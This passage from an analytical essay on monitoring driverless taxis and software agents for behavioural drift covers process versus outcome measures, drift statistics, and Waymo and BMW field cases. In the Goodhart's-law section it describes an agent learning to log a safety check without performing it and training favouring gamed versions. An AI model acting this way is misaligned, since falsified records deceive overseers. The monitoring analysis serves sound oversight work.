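| Between hospitals, single years | 204 | 16 | 11 | 177 |
| Between hospitals, averaged over years | 38 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Within the same hospital over time | 38 | 3 | 2 | 33 |

*Counts derived from the percentages in Salampessy and colleagues. The tests include the few structure indicators.*

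If there were no links, about 10 of the 204 single-year tests would be significant by chance, half in each direction. The actual results are only a little better than that. Indicators with the strongest scientific support did no better, with six significant results in each direction out of 106 tests. Earlier American studies were inconsistent. One study of heart disease and pneumonia found 31 of 39 associations significant, though they predicted only small differences in deaths. Two studies of surgery found 1 of 21 and 1 of 16 significant.

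The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to drift because it tracks each hospital as its practice changes. Salampessy and colleagues concluded that these indicators are unsuitable proxies for changes in a hospital's outcomes over time but remain useful to hospital managers.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use process measures as a substitute for measuring harm. It is weaker evidence that the processes themselves don't matter, for a reason McAuliffe gave in 1979. A trial keeps everything else equal, so an effective treatment produces a visible difference. In hospital statistics other factors vary too, and other causes of death can hide that difference completely.

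The figures from Mant and Hicks show how easily this can happen. Suppose the use of their four treatments varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, around an average of one half. This makes death rates vary by 0.8 points. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 2 points in a hospital with 450 patients, and differences between the patients might add another 3. The correlation between treatment and deaths then has a size of about

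$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 2^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.2$$

The Dutch study had just under an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 in a single year, so it could easily have missed this one. Averaging over several years removes some of the chance variation, and there the expected results outnumbered the unexpected ones eight to two. This may indicate a weak but real link, although Salampessy and colleagues saw no consistent pattern. The result within hospitals is harder to dismiss, because they estimated that the study was almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.3 there. Smaller correlations are still possible, since a hospital's practice may not change much from year to year.

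Bad outcomes can also lead to better process. A hospital with many infections may respond by giving antibiotics more carefully, so good process and bad outcomes appear together. The same could happen with taxis if engineers make them more cautious in cities where they have recently crashed.

Process measures share some of the statistical problems of outcome measures. Tinmouth's *Unpacking quality indicators* discusses a 2018 study by Abel and colleagues, which examined 16 indicators of how well more than 7,000 English general practices diagnose cancer. Depending on the indicator, chance accounted for 7 to 85 percent of the variation between practices, and patients' age and sex accounted for another 5 to 75 percent. Chance affected process indicators less than outcome indicators, and process indicators could generally distinguish between practices when outcome indicators couldn't. This supports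 the claim that process measures are more sensitive, but analysts still have to adjust them for the mix of cases.

Unlike a hospital regulator, an operator of driverless cars can record each decision together with what happened next, so it doesn't have to infer the link between decisions and outcomes from averages. It could even assign two software versions to its cars at random, as in a medical trial. But crashes are much rarer than deaths after a heart attack. If one in 2,000 short-gap turns led to a crash, and one in 4,000 turns with a slightly longer gap did, an operator would need about 90,000 turns of each kind to be reasonably sure of the difference. The January taxis make 180 short-gap turns per million miles, so they would have to drive about 500 million miles to make that many.

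The evidence for most driving indicators is therefore indirect. Perren and colleagues chose their indicators because similar behaviour is associated with crashes among human drivers, or because the car clearly needs the ability being measured. For some decisions, physics makes the link to crashes convincing enough. For example, a taxi that needs 4 seconds to cross a lane and turns into a 3-second gap will be hit unless somebody brakes or swerves. For others, such as a slightly jerkier ride, the link is mostly a guess.

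A measure of decisions can detect drift even if it doesn't track harm. But operators need to know how the measure relates to harm to judge whether the drift is dangerous, and they are likely to ignore an alarm they can't interpret.

### When the measure misses what changed

A process measure covers only the decisions that someone chose to record. Mant and Hicks said their own analysis had a serious limitation because it included only treatments with proven effects. It would miss a decline in the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests, even though that decline would appear in the death rate. The English cancer indicators have the same weakness. Their process measures cover screening, referral and one kind of examination, but survival also depends on everything that follows.

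Driverless cars pose another problem because the system under test often collects the data. A taxi that fails to detect a red light may drive through it and record no violation. If it slowly got worse at recognising lights, recorded violations could stay the same or even fall. Perren and colleagues expected cars to be unable to detect some of their own traffic offences.

One response is to add more indicators and more independent sources. Perren and colleagues would supplement the car's data with police reports, investigations and reports from the public. In UL 4600, the safety case also helps developers see which claims lack an indicator. However, Ratiu and colleagues doubt that developers can attach indicators to every claim in a large safety case. And although crossing an indicator's threshold shows that the claim is false, staying below it doesn't show that the claim is true.

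They propose monitoring the indicators themselves with *meta-indicators*. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. If a taxi hits a cyclist while every measure of its decisions looks normal, the developer knows that a measure may be missing.

This gets more information from each crash than a crash rate does, since a single crash can reveal a gap in the monitoring without any statistical test for a rise in crashes. It is also a concession to supporters of outcome measures, because the gap becomes visible only after somebody is harmed or nearly harmed. Many crashes will also provide no information about the indicators, such as those in which another driver hits a taxi waiting at a light.

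### When the link to harm weakens

A process can be sensible to measure and later turn out not to matter. Before 1995, a combined analysis of trials suggested that intravenous magnesium might help heart-attack patients, but large trials later failed to support this. A hospital that tracked its magnesium use would have had a precise measure with no known connection to survival.

With driverless cars, the link between decisions and harm can weaken because the car changes. Suppose that in January a taxi needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, so a 6-second gap leaves 2 seconds to spare. If a later version crosses in 3 seconds, a 5-second gap leaves the same margin, and the taxi may be no more dangerous when it takes one. But an indicator that counts short gaps would rise, and the fleet would appear to have become reckless.

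The opposite error, missing an increase in risk, is worse. If a new version crosses more slowly and needs 5 seconds, a 6-second gap leaves only 1 second to spare. If the taxis kept accepting the same gaps, the indicator wouldn't change even though each turn had become riskier.

Defenders of process measures can respond by choosing a measure closer to the mechanism of harm. Post-encroachment time, the margin in these examples, would reveal the second problem and avoid the false alarm in the first. But it depends more on what other drivers do, so it has some of the same difficulties as near misses.

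They can also recheck the link periodically, as with near misses. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 highly recommends comparing the leading metrics' predictions with the lagging metrics' later results, and adjusting the leading metrics accordingly. Perren and colleagues suggest reviewing what happened after each alarm. In their example, 10 percent of an indicator's alarms end in harm such as a collision, 60 percent are clearly risky situations and 30 percent are false. They rate this indicator as seven times as useful as counting harm alone. If the 90 percent of alarms that didn't end in harm were all false, the indicator would add nothing.

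That review is much faster than waiting for a change in the crash rate. But the factor of seven assumes that a clearly risky situation is as informative as a collision, and the evidence on near misses gives reason to doubt this. A full check against crashes is still slow, so it is most useful for decisions whose link to harm is stable. For example, the distance a car needs to stop on a wet road changes much less than the time it needs to cross a lane, which can change with one software update.

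### When the measure becomes a target

People judged by a measure may improve their score without improving what it is meant to track, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Process measures are particularly vulnerable because staff control their own actions and records much more directly than they control who survives.

One way to raise a score without improving care is to exclude more patients from it. Imagine a hospital with 100 heart-attack patients that records 20 as unsuitable for a clot-dissolving drug and treats 60 of the remaining 80, for a score of 75 percent. The next year it again treats 60 of 100 similar patients but records 35 as unsuitable, so its score rises to 92 percent. Tinmouth notes that process indicators can vary in this way, without any difference in care, when hospitals or practices apply exclusions differently.

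Despite concern about gaming, there is limited evidence of how often it happens. Salampessy and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for their weak correlations but don't demonstrate it. They also note that Dutch hospitals, unlike American ones, didn't lose part of their annual fees for failing to report, which should have reduced the temptation.

An autonomous system can game a measure without anyone intending it. If engineers reward a driving model for stopping completely at stop signs, training may produce a car that stops completely and then pulls out too soon. A software agent that must record a safety check before deleting a file can learn to write the record without doing the check. Selection can have the same effect as training. If a company tests 20 candidate versions and releases the one with the best score, it will tend to pick versions that do well on the measure, including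 any that do well by gaming it.

A developer could also exploit its freedom to choose its own claims. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that, under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case must define what "safe" means. A company whose taxis exceed a limit of 3 percent could raise the limit to 5 percent. Perren and colleagues see advantages in letting each manufacturer set thresholds at first, because a suitable value depends on the car and where it drives. A regulator could set common thresholds once it has more data. Until then, it would need to see the evidence behind each manufacturer's values.

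Supporters of process measures have reasonable answers to most of this. Publishing the exclusions would reveal that the share of patients the hospital calls unsuitable rose from 20 to 35 percent. An operator can pair each measure with another that gets worse if someone games the first. For example, it can track complete stops together with how much space the car leaves when it pulls out. It can also keep some measures out of training and release decisions, so that nothing pushes the system to satisfy them. That protection gradually disappears if engineers correct every problem these measures reveal and keep only the versions that pass.

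Outcome measures are harder to improve without making the system safer, so they remain the last check, but they are slow. Suppose the invented operator halves its recorded share of short-gap turns by changing how it counts gaps, while its cars drive as before. If the drop were real, left-turn crashes should also have halved, from 0.12 to 0.06 per million miles. An analyst would need about 190 million miles of driving to establish that they hadn't, which would take a fleet of Waymo's size almost a year.

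## How decisions are monitored for drift

The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes four stages of drift monitoring. Monitors select the old and new data, summarise each set, measure the difference between the summaries, and adjust that difference for chance variation. For an autonomous system, the operator also has to choose which decisions to record, allow for changes in the mix of situations the system faces, and find out whether anyone intended the change in its decisions.

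Another hypothetical taxi fleet makes 4,000 left turns a week on which the first gap in traffic is short, and the taxi either takes it or waits. The taxis take 10 percent of these gaps at first, and the share rises by 0.1 percentage points a week to 12 percent after 20 weeks.

### Choosing what to record

The simplest record of a decision is a yes or no, such as whether the taxi took the gap. An operator can also record the length of the gap, the time to spare, or which of several actions the taxi chose.

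Engineers who monitor machine-learning models often track the models' errors, which are an outcome measure. The survey considers this unsuitable for monitoring in general, because error rates reveal only the changes that affect them.

Checking each feature separately can also miss a change. Suppose the taxis start to take more short gaps in the rain and fewer in dry weather. The overall share could stay at 10 percent with no change in the amount of rain. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for checking machine-learning data, describes a *domain classifier* that can find such combinations. This is a second model, trained to tell old records from new ones. A score near 0.5 means it does no better than guessing, and a score near 1 means the two periods are easy to tell apart. The engineer then has to work out what differs between the periods. Seldon's library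 includes a version of the classifier that indicates which features it used.

An operator who records many features has to make each test stricter, as with separate types of crash. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of features, so with 20 features and an overall rate of 5 percent, each test is allowed a rate of 0.25 percent. According to Seldon, this is stricter than necessary for related features, such as the length of a gap and the time to spare. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more real changes.

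### Adjusting for the situation

To keep a changed situation mix from looking like drift, an analyst can adjust the share of short gaps taken with fixed weights, as with crash rates from different cities:

$$\text{adjusted share} = \sum_s w(s) \times a(s)$$

Here w(s) is how often situation s occurred in the reference period, and a(s) is the share of short gaps that the taxis now take in it. In this example the only two situations are a clear and a blocked view of oncoming traffic:

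| Case | Short gaps met with a clear view | Share taken (clear / blocked) | Overall share | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 50% | 14% / 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Easier streets, no drift | 75% | 14% / 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Same streets, drift | 50% | 16% / 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Harder streets, drift | 25% | 16% / 8% | 10% | 12% |

Without the adjustment, easier streets cause a false alarm. The bottom row shows a worse problem, because the taxis have become bolder in both situations but the overall share hasn't changed.

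The adjustment makes the result somewhat less precise. In the bottom row, only 1,000 of the week's 4,000 gaps have a clear view, but they get half the weight in the adjusted share. As a result, the adjusted share's standard error is about a third larger than the overall share's.

Grouping works for a few kinds of situation, but if every combination of rain, light, traffic speed and road layout had its own group, most groups would contain hardly any turns. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed a statistical test for such cases. Their example model identifies animals in photographs taken by day and night. A batch of night photographs always differs from a reference set that includes daylight, so an ordinary test would raise an alarm every night. Engineers commonly respond by making the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it worse at detecting the changes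 they care about.

One method first estimates how likely each record is to come from the recent period, given only its context, such as the time of day. It then shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times according to those probabilities. The shuffled data show how large a difference between old and new records to expect if only the context has changed, and the monitor raises an alarm when the real difference is clearly larger.

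Cobb and Van Looveren give the most weight to situations that are common now, whereas the formula above weights situations by how common they were in the reference period. Their weighting is better for judging present risk, while fixed weights make it easier to compare many periods. Neither approach can assess a situation that never occurred in the reference period. If the taxis start to drive in snow, for example, the operator has no earlier decisions in snow to compare with.

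The analyst also has to avoid adjusting for anything the taxis control. Suppose the taxis have begun to approach intersections faster, and this leads them to take more short gaps. An analyst who compares only turns with the same approach speed could find no change, because the adjustment hides the drift.

### Choosing the reference period

The reference can move or stay fixed. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, uses both. A *moving reference* is always the period just before the current one. A *fixed reference* is a set of data from before the drift, used for comparison with every later period.

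For two shares p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ decisions, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the left-turn fleet gives very different results depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Difference in share taken | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One week with the week before | 0.1 points | about 0.15 |
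| Week 20 with one week before the drift | 2.0 points | 2.9 |
| Weeks 11–20 with weeks 1–10 | 1.0 points | 4.5 |
| Weeks 11–20 with ten weeks before the drift | 1.55 points | 7.1 |

When a fleet drifts for months, a monitor that compares each week with the one before has a 5.3 percent chance of raising an alarm in any given week. The chance is 5.0 percent in a fleet that hasn't changed, so the monitor is nearly useless for detecting this drift.

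Longer periods make a moving reference much better at detecting slow drift. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes the general trade-off between long windows of data, which suit slow drift, and short ones, which reveal a sudden change sooner. But for any window length, some drift is too slow for a moving reference to detect. If the share rose a tenth as fast, two adjacent ten-week periods would differ by only about half a standard error. The share would still reach 12 percent in less than four years, and a fixed reference would show the rise clearly.

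An operator can also leave a gap between the two periods, for instance by comparing this week with the same week three months ago. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) reports that researchers have used such gaps to find gradual changes in records of business processes. It adds that the right gap is hard to choose and that a poor choice can miss some drifts. Running several comparisons with different gaps can reduce this problem, but it either produces more false alarms or requires a stricter threshold for each comparison.

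Some monitors update the reference gradually. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared this approach with several others. They used a model that predicts from breast scans whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a tumour. Four sources of patient data stood in for four hospitals. The researchers inserted artificial drift into the model's predictions and tested five ways of monitoring them:

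| Reference | Drift detected | Drift-free batches without an alarm | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's own past | 86% | 86% | 0.77 |
| All hospitals' past, gradually adapted to each hospital | 82% | 79% | 0.74 |
| All hospitals' past | 90% | 65% | 0.72 |
| First batch after the model enters service | 66% | 80% | 0.69 |
| All hospitals' past, with all new data pooled too | 55% | 93% | 0.67 |

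*Results from Rafael-Palou and colleagues. The F1 score combines the share of drift detected with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.*

Differences between the hospitals explain much of this pattern. When the reference is an average of all four, a hospital with unusual patients appears to have drifted, so false alarms are common. Pooling the new data makes a change at one hospital harder to detect. For a taxi operator, the equivalent of comparing each hospital with its own past is using a separate reference for each city.

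The results are weaker evidence about gradual drift because the researchers inserted abrupt drift and found that smaller drifts were harder to detect. Two of the four hospitals had only 11 and 14 reference cases. Scores also varied, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.37, so the ranking might change with other data. In the simulation, the researchers didn't examine what caused a drift or whether it made the predictions less accurate.

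The adaptive method can also miss slow drift, a weakness that an abrupt change would not reveal. It updates its reference only after a batch that raises no alarm, which keeps obvious drift out of the reference but lets slow drift in. If the left-turn monitor gave each new week a weight of one-tenth in its reference, the reference would lag the rising share by about ten weeks. The difference would level off at 1 percentage point, or about 2 standard errors, however far the share rose.

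A fixed reference avoids this, but every intended update triggers alarms. If engineers deliberately raise the share of short gaps taken to 13 percent, the monitor will raise an alarm almost every week from then on. Starting a new reference after each update would stop these alarms, but frequent resets turn a fixed reference into a moving one. If five updates each raise the share by 0.4 points and engineers reset the reference after each, a one-week comparison never shows a change of more than about 0.6 standard errors.

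### Measuring the difference

To compare two values of a single share, the analyst only needs to subtract one from the other. When the taxi has several possible actions, the analyst needs a distance between two distributions, each listing how often every action occurs.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is one such distance. If P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of action i in the old and new periods, and M(i) is the average of the two, then

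$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P(i)\ln\frac{P(i)}{M(i)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q(i)\ln\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they share no actions. Dividing by ln 2 gives a scale from 0 to 1.

For the left-turn fleet, P is 10 percent "take" and 90 percent "wait", and Q is 12 and 88 percent. The divergence is 0.0005, which is small on a scale that goes up to 0.69 but statistically significant, consistent with the earlier difference of 2.9 standard errors. With 4,000 decisions in each week, chance alone would produce an average divergence of only 0.00006, and a value above 0.00024 in just 5 percent of comparisons. To interpret a raw divergence, the analyst has to compare it with what chance would produce for the same number of decisions and categories.

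The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* is for measurements such as the length of each accepted gap. For each length x, let F(x) be the share of accepted gaps that are no longer than x. The test uses the largest vertical distance between the old and new curves:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{now}(x) - F_{ref}(x) \right|$$

If both periods contain n turns, a threshold of about 1.36 × √(2/n) gives a 5 percent false alarm rate. With 4,000 turns in each, the threshold is 0.030. The test is a common default because it requires no assumption about the shape of the curves.

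According to DataEval, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is more sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution than at the extremes. For left turns, the extremes matter most. Suppose the share of turns into gaps of under 4 seconds doubles from 1 to 2 percent and the rest of the curve hardly changes. D is then about 0.01, far below the threshold, although the two shares differ by 3.7 standard errors. DataEval suggests the Anderson-Darling test for changes at the extremes, and the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up differences along the whole curve, for slow and diffuse changes.

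A general distance is most useful when nobody knows which decisions will change. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the Spanish bank Santander, compares a broad monitor with a narrow one in a simulation. At each step, software agents made 400 decisions across eight categories, one of which was prohibited and made up about 1 percent of decisions at the start. The broad monitor used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the shares of all eight categories with their expected shares, while the narrow one tracked only the prohibited category.

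The researchers ran 200 simulations, half of them with drift. For the first 70 steps of the drift, the agents' choices shifted only among harmless actions. Then the prohibited action's share of decisions began to rise towards 35 percent. Both monitors had false alarm rates of at most 5 percent. The broad monitor raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before the prohibited action passed 10 percent of decisions, compared with 12 steps for the narrow one.

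That large lead follows from how the researchers built the drift, which left the narrow monitor nothing to detect during the first 70 steps. The researchers acknowledge this and reject any claim that the broad monitor is better in general. Both monitors eventually separated the drifting runs from the others perfectly, so the experiment is informative only about timing, and only for drift that begins in harmless actions.

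The broad monitor would probably have been slower if the prohibited action had become more common from the beginning while all the others became less common. Under the standard formula for such tests, comparing eight categories requires about 1.8 times as many decisions as tracking only the growing one. The simulation is also limited evidence on the larger dispute between process and outcome measures, because its "outcome" is a prohibited action, which is itself a decision, and it does not include any resulting harm.

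The researchers also note that a broad monitor can react to harmless changes and can miss harm that leaves the shares of the monitored actions unchanged. They propose testing the divergence against simpler methods in the field to see whether it adds anything.

### Stream detectors

The comparisons so far use fixed blocks of data, such as weeks. A *stream detector* updates its calculation with each new decision or small batch, so the analyst doesn't need to choose the blocks in advance.

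*ADWIN*, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps one window of recent data and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by enough, it raises an alarm and discards older data. If they don't, the window keeps growing. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) explains that ADWIN relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. In the original version, the two averages have to differ by more than

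$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4N}{\alpha}}$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, N is their total and α controls false alarms. The bound is strict because ADWIN makes a large number of comparisons, any of which could produce a false alarm.

After 20 weeks of drift in the left-turn fleet, a window that began with the drift holds 80,000 decisions. With α at 0.002, a common default, the window's two halves must differ by 2.2 percentage points for ADWIN to raise an alarm, and they differ by 1.0. If the share kept rising at the same pace, the alarm would come about 34 weeks after the drift began, when the share had reached 13.4 percent. A long stable period before the drift would shorten the delay, as would a later version of the bound that accounts for the variability of the data. ADWIN is slow here, but it finds the drift because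 it keeps old data until it detects a change.

The *Page-Hinkley test* is a relative of the cumulative-sum chart that replaces the known normal level with a running average:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \bar{x}_i - a), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t - \min_{i \le t} m_i > h$$

Here xᵢ is the latest value, x̄ᵢ is the average of all values so far, a is a small allowance and h is the alarm threshold. This is convenient for a new system whose normal behaviour nobody has measured yet.

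The running average makes slow drift harder to detect because it rises too. If the test starts when the drift does, the average share taken is about 11 percent by week 20, when the current share is 12, so only half of the rise counts towards an alarm. An operator who has good data from before the drift should use them to set the normal level instead.

### Setting the alarm

According to the survey on concept drift, a small enough change will escape detection with any finite amount of data. Analysts therefore usually set the threshold to limit false alarms rather than missed drift.

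To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent over 20 weekly tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.0 standard errors. The left-turn monitor would then have only a 44 percent chance of raising an alarm in week 20 with a one-week reference, compared with 76 percent with a ten-week reference.

A very large fleet has the opposite problem. With 4 million short gaps a week, a rise from 10.0 to 10.1 percent would be nearly 5 standard errors, and the monitor would raise alarms about changes too small to matter. One of DataEval's detectors prevents this by counting at most 75 observations, so that only a shift of at least about 0.2 standard deviations triggers it. A taxi operator could instead require a minimum change, such as half a percentage point, as well as statistical significance.

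The threshold also has to match the comparison the monitor makes. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows how badly monitoring can go wrong when it doesn't. The paper's method monitors the reasoning that a software agent writes down before it acts. It converts each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the average of the latest 100 vectors with the average from an approved reference set.

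For the most closely supervised agents, the reference set holds 500 examples. One common way to set the threshold is to split this set into halves and measure how much they differ by chance. This makes the threshold too low, because the monitor compares all 500 examples with a sample of only 100, and that difference varies more by chance. The expected squared difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the monitor's comparison, which is about 50 percent larger. As a result, the monitor wrongly flagged about 90 percent of the unchanged agents in this group, instead of the intended 5 percent.

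When the researchers instead drew random samples of 500 and 100 to set the threshold, the monitor classified all 17 simulated agents correctly. The ten unchanged agents stayed below the threshold and the seven drifting ones exceeded it.

The warning about mismatched sample sizes is useful for any monitor. The perfect score is much less informative because the researchers used artificial vectors in place of real reasoning, reported a single random run and inserted a large drift. The drifting agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the simulation doesn't show how the method would handle drift that starts below the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

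### Finding out why decisions changed

After an alarm, people have to find the cause. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend two levels of response. If the difference is up to 1.5 times the threshold, a person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while it keeps working. If the difference is larger, or a smaller one persists for too long, the operator takes the agent out of service. This limits the disruption from false alarms without ignoring persistent changes.

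For a taxi fleet, engineers would first check whether the recording itself had changed, for instance because a new sensor measures gaps differently. They would then use replay to test whether recent software updates explain the change.

Because replay gives both versions the same situations, it can reveal very small changes. Suppose the 0.1-point weekly rise comes from weekly updates. On the street, chance variation hides the difference between two weeks. In a replay of 4,000 recorded short gaps, a version that always decides the same way in the same situation would take 404 where the previous version took 400. If the 404 include all of the earlier 400, engineers can look up the four extra gaps and see what they have in common. Replaying the first and last versions would show the 80 extra gaps from the whole 20 weeks, so an operator should keep old versions as well as old data.

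However, replay can also miss a change in decisions, because recorded road users don't react. For example, a new version might edge forward while it waits. On a real street, an oncoming driver might slow down in response, which would lengthen a 5-second gap to 6 seconds, and the taxi would go. In the recording, the driver keeps the same speed and the taxi waits. The replay would show no change in the gaps taken, even though the new version would turn more often in traffic. Once the new version moves differently, the recorded camera view also no longer matches its position. Replay is therefore most reliable up to the first action that differs. Engineers can use simulated road users who react, but the result then depends on how realistic those reactions are.

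Software agents pose a similar problem, because a database or another agent may respond differently to a new action. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods that record everything an agent receives from outside and play it back. They conclude that replay can reproduce the recorded setup but cannot establish how the whole deployed system will behave. An agent may also act differently when it repeats the same task, so they recommend running it many times with an unchanged setup to measure its normal variation.

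They also describe a *frozen twin*, a copy of the system as it was at approval, including its starting memory. Engineers periodically give the twin a sample of the working system's tasks. If both run the same software, a difference beyond normal variation suggests that what the working system has accumulated since approval is the cause. This method combines the advantages of a fixed reference and of replay, because it compares the working system with the approved one on current tasks.

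Once operators find the cause of a change, they still need to determine whether anyone intended it. This is easier if they record the expected effect before each update. For example, engineers might approve a rise from 14 to 15 percent in the share of short gaps taken with a clear view, and no change with a blocked view. After the update, the monitor uses those figures as its new expected values. A rise to 17 percent, or any rise with a blocked view, would still trigger an alarm.

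The original reference remains useful after the operator approves a new one. In the bank simulation, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues held the expected behaviour fixed, but they advise keeping the old version for audit if an operator updates it. A yearly comparison with the original can then show whether many small approved changes have added up to a change that nobody would have approved in a single step.

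### BMW's monitoring in the field

BMW's *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, including how BMW monitors the system in customers' cars. Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. As it is a Level 3 system, the driver can look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals.

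Before release, BMW estimated how often dangerous situations would occur and how often each part of the system would fail in them. After release, it watches the fleet for deviations from the expected safety behaviour. The researchers say the estimates could turn out wrong because the developers might have overlooked a dangerous situation, real conditions might differ from their assumptions, or the mix of situations might change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

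Their example of monitoring concerns *minimal-risk manoeuvres*, in which the car brings itself to a safe state, typically a controlled stop, when it can't continue and the driver hasn't taken over. A dedicated team analyses every such manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. If an unexpected cluster appears in a region or on a stretch of road, BMW uses criteria set in advance to decide whether to shut the system down there immediately.

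Counting these manoeuvres is a process measure, and because each one is reviewed, BMW doesn't have to wait for a statistically significant rise. This approach seems to work best for sudden local problems, such as confusing road markings after construction work. A slow rise across the whole fleet might not produce a cluster anywhere, so to detect it BMW would need to compare the overall rate with a fixed reference. The safety estimates could serve as that reference, because they don't change when the fleet does.

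Estimating how often each part of a system fails can also reveal drift earlier than tracking failures of the whole system. In an illustration by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. The sensors miss about 1, 2 and 3 pedestrians in 1,000, respectively, and the car fails to react to about 1 in 90,000. If all three sensors slowly became twice as likely to miss someone, the car would fail to react about four times as often. By the formula used earlier for crashes, an analyst could detect the change in the weakest sensor after about 4,000 encounters with pedestrians, but would need roughly 180,000 to detect it from the car's failures to react.

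This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If drift made them more likely to miss the same pedestrian, the risk could rise sharply while each sensor's own record stayed the same. The operator would therefore also have to track how often the sensors fail together.

Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot L3 is operating within expected norms. They give no monitoring figures, so outsiders can't check the claim or tell how small a drift BMW would notice.

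## One fleet seen through both kinds of measure: Waymo in 2025 and 2026

BMW publishes no monitoring figures, but Waymo publishes its crash rates, and since 2025 reporters, schools, police and federal investigators have recorded many of its cars' decisions. The crash rates stayed good throughout this period, while federal and state regulators intervened over how the cars behaved around school buses and construction zones.

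### A more assertive style

For years, a Waymo that reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car let the other car go first. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Katherine Bindley, Wall Street Journal, December 2025) describes how this changed in San Francisco.

Bindley's evidence came from people who had noticed a difference. In September, a driver in a tunnel saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time, which she had never seen anyone do there. A pedestrian said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. One frequent rider used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown because they weren't agile enough. She now thought they handled as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars uncomfortably close. Two police officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them while they were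 discussing how Waymos had started to drive more like people.

Waymo confirmed that it had intended a change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and that it needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that regular software updates keep Waymo's cars from becoming a nuisance. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular violations but said that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, which can conflict with each other.

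This resembles the invented taxi fleet, whose cars accepted slightly shorter gaps each month. The people who noticed the change compared the cars with their memories from a year or more before, which served as a fixed reference period. But nobody outside Waymo knows how gradual the change was, because the company hasn't said which updates changed what. In a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said only that "some of them, at least" drove more as a human would.

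Anecdotes are also a poor way to measure a change in driving. Reporters look for striking examples, and a growing fleet produces more of them even if each car drives as before. A simple process measure would be the monthly share of cases in which the Waymo goes first when it and another car reach a four-way stop at the same time. Waymo could probably calculate this from its recordings, but Bindley reports no such figure.

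### What crash rates could have shown by December 2025

When Bindley asked about safety, Waymo pointed out that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers. That figure couldn't show whether the cars had changed since the summer.

Several of the sightings date from September. At the time, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document with which the US road-safety agency opened an investigation that October. If the new style began on September 1, the cars had driven about 26 million miles in it when the article appeared. With the crash rates and the formula used earlier for a sudden rise, an analyst could have detected only large changes:

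| Outcome | Crashes expected in 26 million miles | Smallest rise an analyst could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Any federally reported crash | 145 | 25% |
| Crash a person would report to police | 33 | 54% |
| Crash with any injury | 17 | 78% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.3 | more than tenfold |

Even this assumes that the analyst knew the old rate exactly and heard of every crash immediately. Waymo usually publishes its data about three months late, so the newest figures available on December 2, 2025 would have run only through June, before any of the September sightings.

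More data might not have settled the matter either, because assertive driving could prevent some crashes while causing others. In most of the 78 serious crashes reviewed earlier, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. If a less hesitant car gets hit from behind less often but cuts off other drivers more often, the total number of crashes could stay the same.

### Stopped school buses

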